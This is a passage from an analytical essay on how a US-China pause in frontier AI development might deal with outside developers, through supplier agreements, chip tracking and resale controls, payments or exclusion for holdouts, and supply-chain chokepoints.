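b(1 − z)/(a + b).

If suppliers cut output by as much as the racers cut demand, z is 1, the price doesn't fall, and nothing leaks. In the earlier example with a = b, suppliers would make 400,000 chips instead of 700,000 and sell each for $6,000 more.

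Suppliers might gain from this. If many competing firms make the chips, the higher price brings them $2.4 billion more on the 400,000 they still sell, while the 300,000 they no longer make would have earned them only about $0.9 billion. Outsiders would pay for the arrangement through higher prices. It would effectively be a cartel, so its members would be tempted to cheat, and it would need permission from competition authorities.

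A single dominant supplier has less to gain, because it could already set the price that suited it best. It would probably want compensation. If it made $20,000 on each chip, withholding 300,000 chips a year would cost it $6 billion a year. The pausing racers could pay that, but the supplier would have to convince them that it wouldn't take the money and sell the chips anyway.

Paying suppliers to stay idle also attracts new ones. *Buy Coal!* (Harstad, 2012) proposes that countries that want to limit emissions buy coal deposits abroad and leave them in the ground. This prevents leakage because nobody can make another deposit. But a company that saw its competitors being paid to keep chip factories idle could build one of its own, at least if it could buy the machines.

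A major supplier, Nvidia, is already one of the six signatories to the White House Accord of September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding" and that leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

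The accord does not commit Nvidia to what a pause would need from a supplier, because its four layers of controls and audits cover only each company's own AI models. They apply to Nvidia as an AI developer but not as a chip seller. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the labs race as hard as before, with half of their computing power in research. Turning the accord into law, a possibility mentioned in its text, would make the controls compulsory but would still let each lab choose its own speed.

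It does give the six companies a regular meeting where they can agree on safety standards. They could discuss limits on speed or sales there, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, warns that even the planned meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

Nvidia's other commitments have the opposite effect. The Star's *Nvidia backs OpenAI in massive Ohio AI hub* (2026) reports that Nvidia has agreed to spend up to $105 billion to support a data centre campus for OpenAI. OpenAI can lease up to about eight gigawatts there, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028. If OpenAI joined a pause and no longer needed the space, the campus would be a case of fixed supply. Its backers would want another tenant, and if the pause didn't cover suppliers, they could choose one outside it.

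### Controls on resale and remote use

A promise by the chipmaker covers only the first sale. The buyer may resell the chips, smuggle them to another country or rent them out over the internet. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what governments would need in order to restrain AI development if they later decided to. The plan he examines would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, ban training runs above a certain size, and track each new chip from the factory.

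Barnett recommends that new chips work only if they can prove their location. The mechanism must always be on, because owners who could switch it off could hide where their chips were. He also suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres. Small buyers could still use AI chips, but the chips would stay in a few places that inspectors could visit.

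Renting out chips suits a pause better than selling them in one respect, because a data centre can cut off a customer but a chipmaker can't take back a chip it has sold. However, renting also lets a data centre replace a paused customer with an outsider within days. The US rule of November 2026 deals with part of this problem by requiring licences for chips that will serve Chinese companies remotely. A rule for a joint pause would have to cover every outsider, including American ones, and apply to installed chips as well as new ones.

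Controls may also come too late. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. If the two leaders spent a year negotiating a pause in public, everyone else could use that time to buy chips.

Smaller stocks of hidden chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that this progress cuts the computing power needed for a given level of AI by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. An outsider with one hundredth of the computing power it needs today would have enough after 4.2 years at the lowest rate and after 1.1 years at the highest. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient. This research is harder to monitor than chips, because inspectors might have to interview researchers regularly about their work, and researchers could move to a country that refused to take part.

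Finished models are even harder to contain. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If a lab releases a dangerous model, or someone steals it, outsiders no longer need a supplier's help to train their own. Barnett concludes that a pause has to begin before anyone builds such a model, because no lab can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

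### Giving outsiders a reason to join

The pausing racers can also try to bring outsiders in. In the example with six racers, the sixth gets 25.5 if it stays outside a group of five and 18 if it joins. The five would have to offer it at least 7.5 to join. They could offer that much and still gain, because its joining is worth 4.5 to each of them, or 22.5 in total.

But each of the five would also like to be the one that stays out and receives an offer. Sharing the gains can't keep all six in the group, because each would have to receive at least 25.5, or 153 altogether, and they have only 108 to share. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* that payments can enlarge a coalition if some countries have already committed to it. Two racers could be those committed members if neither could easily withdraw.

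Excluding outsiders from something they need works without such a commitment. In the example, any loss above 7.5 would make the last racer join. The Montreal Protocol used this kind of threat when it restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. As Gan notes, Barrett argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile to take part and comply.

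Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes AI institutions that combine exclusion with a reward. An International AI Agency would monitor whether countries regulate advanced AI properly, and would also promote research and share its benefits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Similarly, within a country, a developer that refused oversight couldn't accumulate enough chips for a leading model.

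Chips are an awkward reward for joining a pause, because they help the new member to cheat. In the agreement game that Gan solves, the members can do enough monitoring to deter a new member with a quarter of the leader's computing power if it is at least 4.9 months behind. The minimum lag rises to 7.3 months if the new member has half the leader's computing power, and to 11.6 months if it has as much as the leader. These figures assume that it learns nothing from the leader. Access to finished AI services, or to computing power in another member's data centre, would be a safer reward because the other members could take it away, though an outsider may value it less for the same reason.

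Exclusion also costs the members money, because every chip they refuse to sell to an outsider is a lost sale. The member that makes the chips bears most of the loss, so the threat of exclusion is believable only if that member values the pause more than the sales or the others compensate it.

### Whether two powers can bring the rest along

One argument that the two governments can hold other companies to a pause is that only a few companies matter. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each kind of equipment on the nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He expected regulators to deal with only five to ten of the biggest companies in the world. Most of the racers near the frontier are also American or Chinese, so the two governments could bind them by law.

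Barnett thinks an agreement between the United States and China could plausibly become the core of a wider system, with each bringing in its allies. Chips are the strongest means of persuasion. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines for producing them, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. All three depend on the United States for their security. A country that wanted to build a leading model against the wishes of both powers would have trouble getting the hardware.

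Some of these suppliers already coordinate through their governments. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatory states affirm a shared commitment to economic security and call a reliable supply chain indispensable to it. But they also anticipate growth across the AI supply chain and rising demand for energy and minerals. Governments that joined to increase sales would need another reason to restrict them during a pause.

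The United States and its partners also control most of the chokepoints in the chip supply. During a pause, China would depend on them to keep chips from outsiders, and it might suspect them of supplying their friends. China has been trying to build its own chip industry so that it no longer needs theirs. If it succeeds, controlling supply will require its cooperation too. That might make the agreement more balanced, but there would be more factories to monitor.

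Barnett gives several reasons why the United States and China are losing their ability to restrain others. If AI development spreads to more countries, more governments will have to agree. If fewer countries align clearly with either power, neither can simply speak for its allies, and the Gulf states' dealings with both are an early example. A war between the two powers would prevent even basic talks, and each side might then want more powerful AI in order to win.

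The hardware is spreading too. Most AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in a few large data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly through smuggling and legal sales. Tracking a large share of chips is not enough if the rest could train a dangerous model. Developers also keep publishing methods for training one model across several sites, which could let an outsider combine groups of chips that are each too small to attract attention. Belfield assumes that leading models will keep needing enormous data centres, and concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if such methods or better algorithms changed that.

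The two views are compatible if the chokepoints are strong for new chips and weak for existing ones. A two-party pause that began soon could still stop most outsiders from expanding if the chip suppliers took part. A pause that began a few years later would have to deal with the chips that outsiders had bought in the meantime.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments may pass that point without noticing. Barnett thinks some of the political obstacles, such as a refusal to accept inspections, could be reversed. But he thinks it would be difficult to track chips again once they had spread, and almost impossible to undo advances in algorithms. A government that rejects inspectors this year can admit them next year, but by then it may no longer know where all the chips are.
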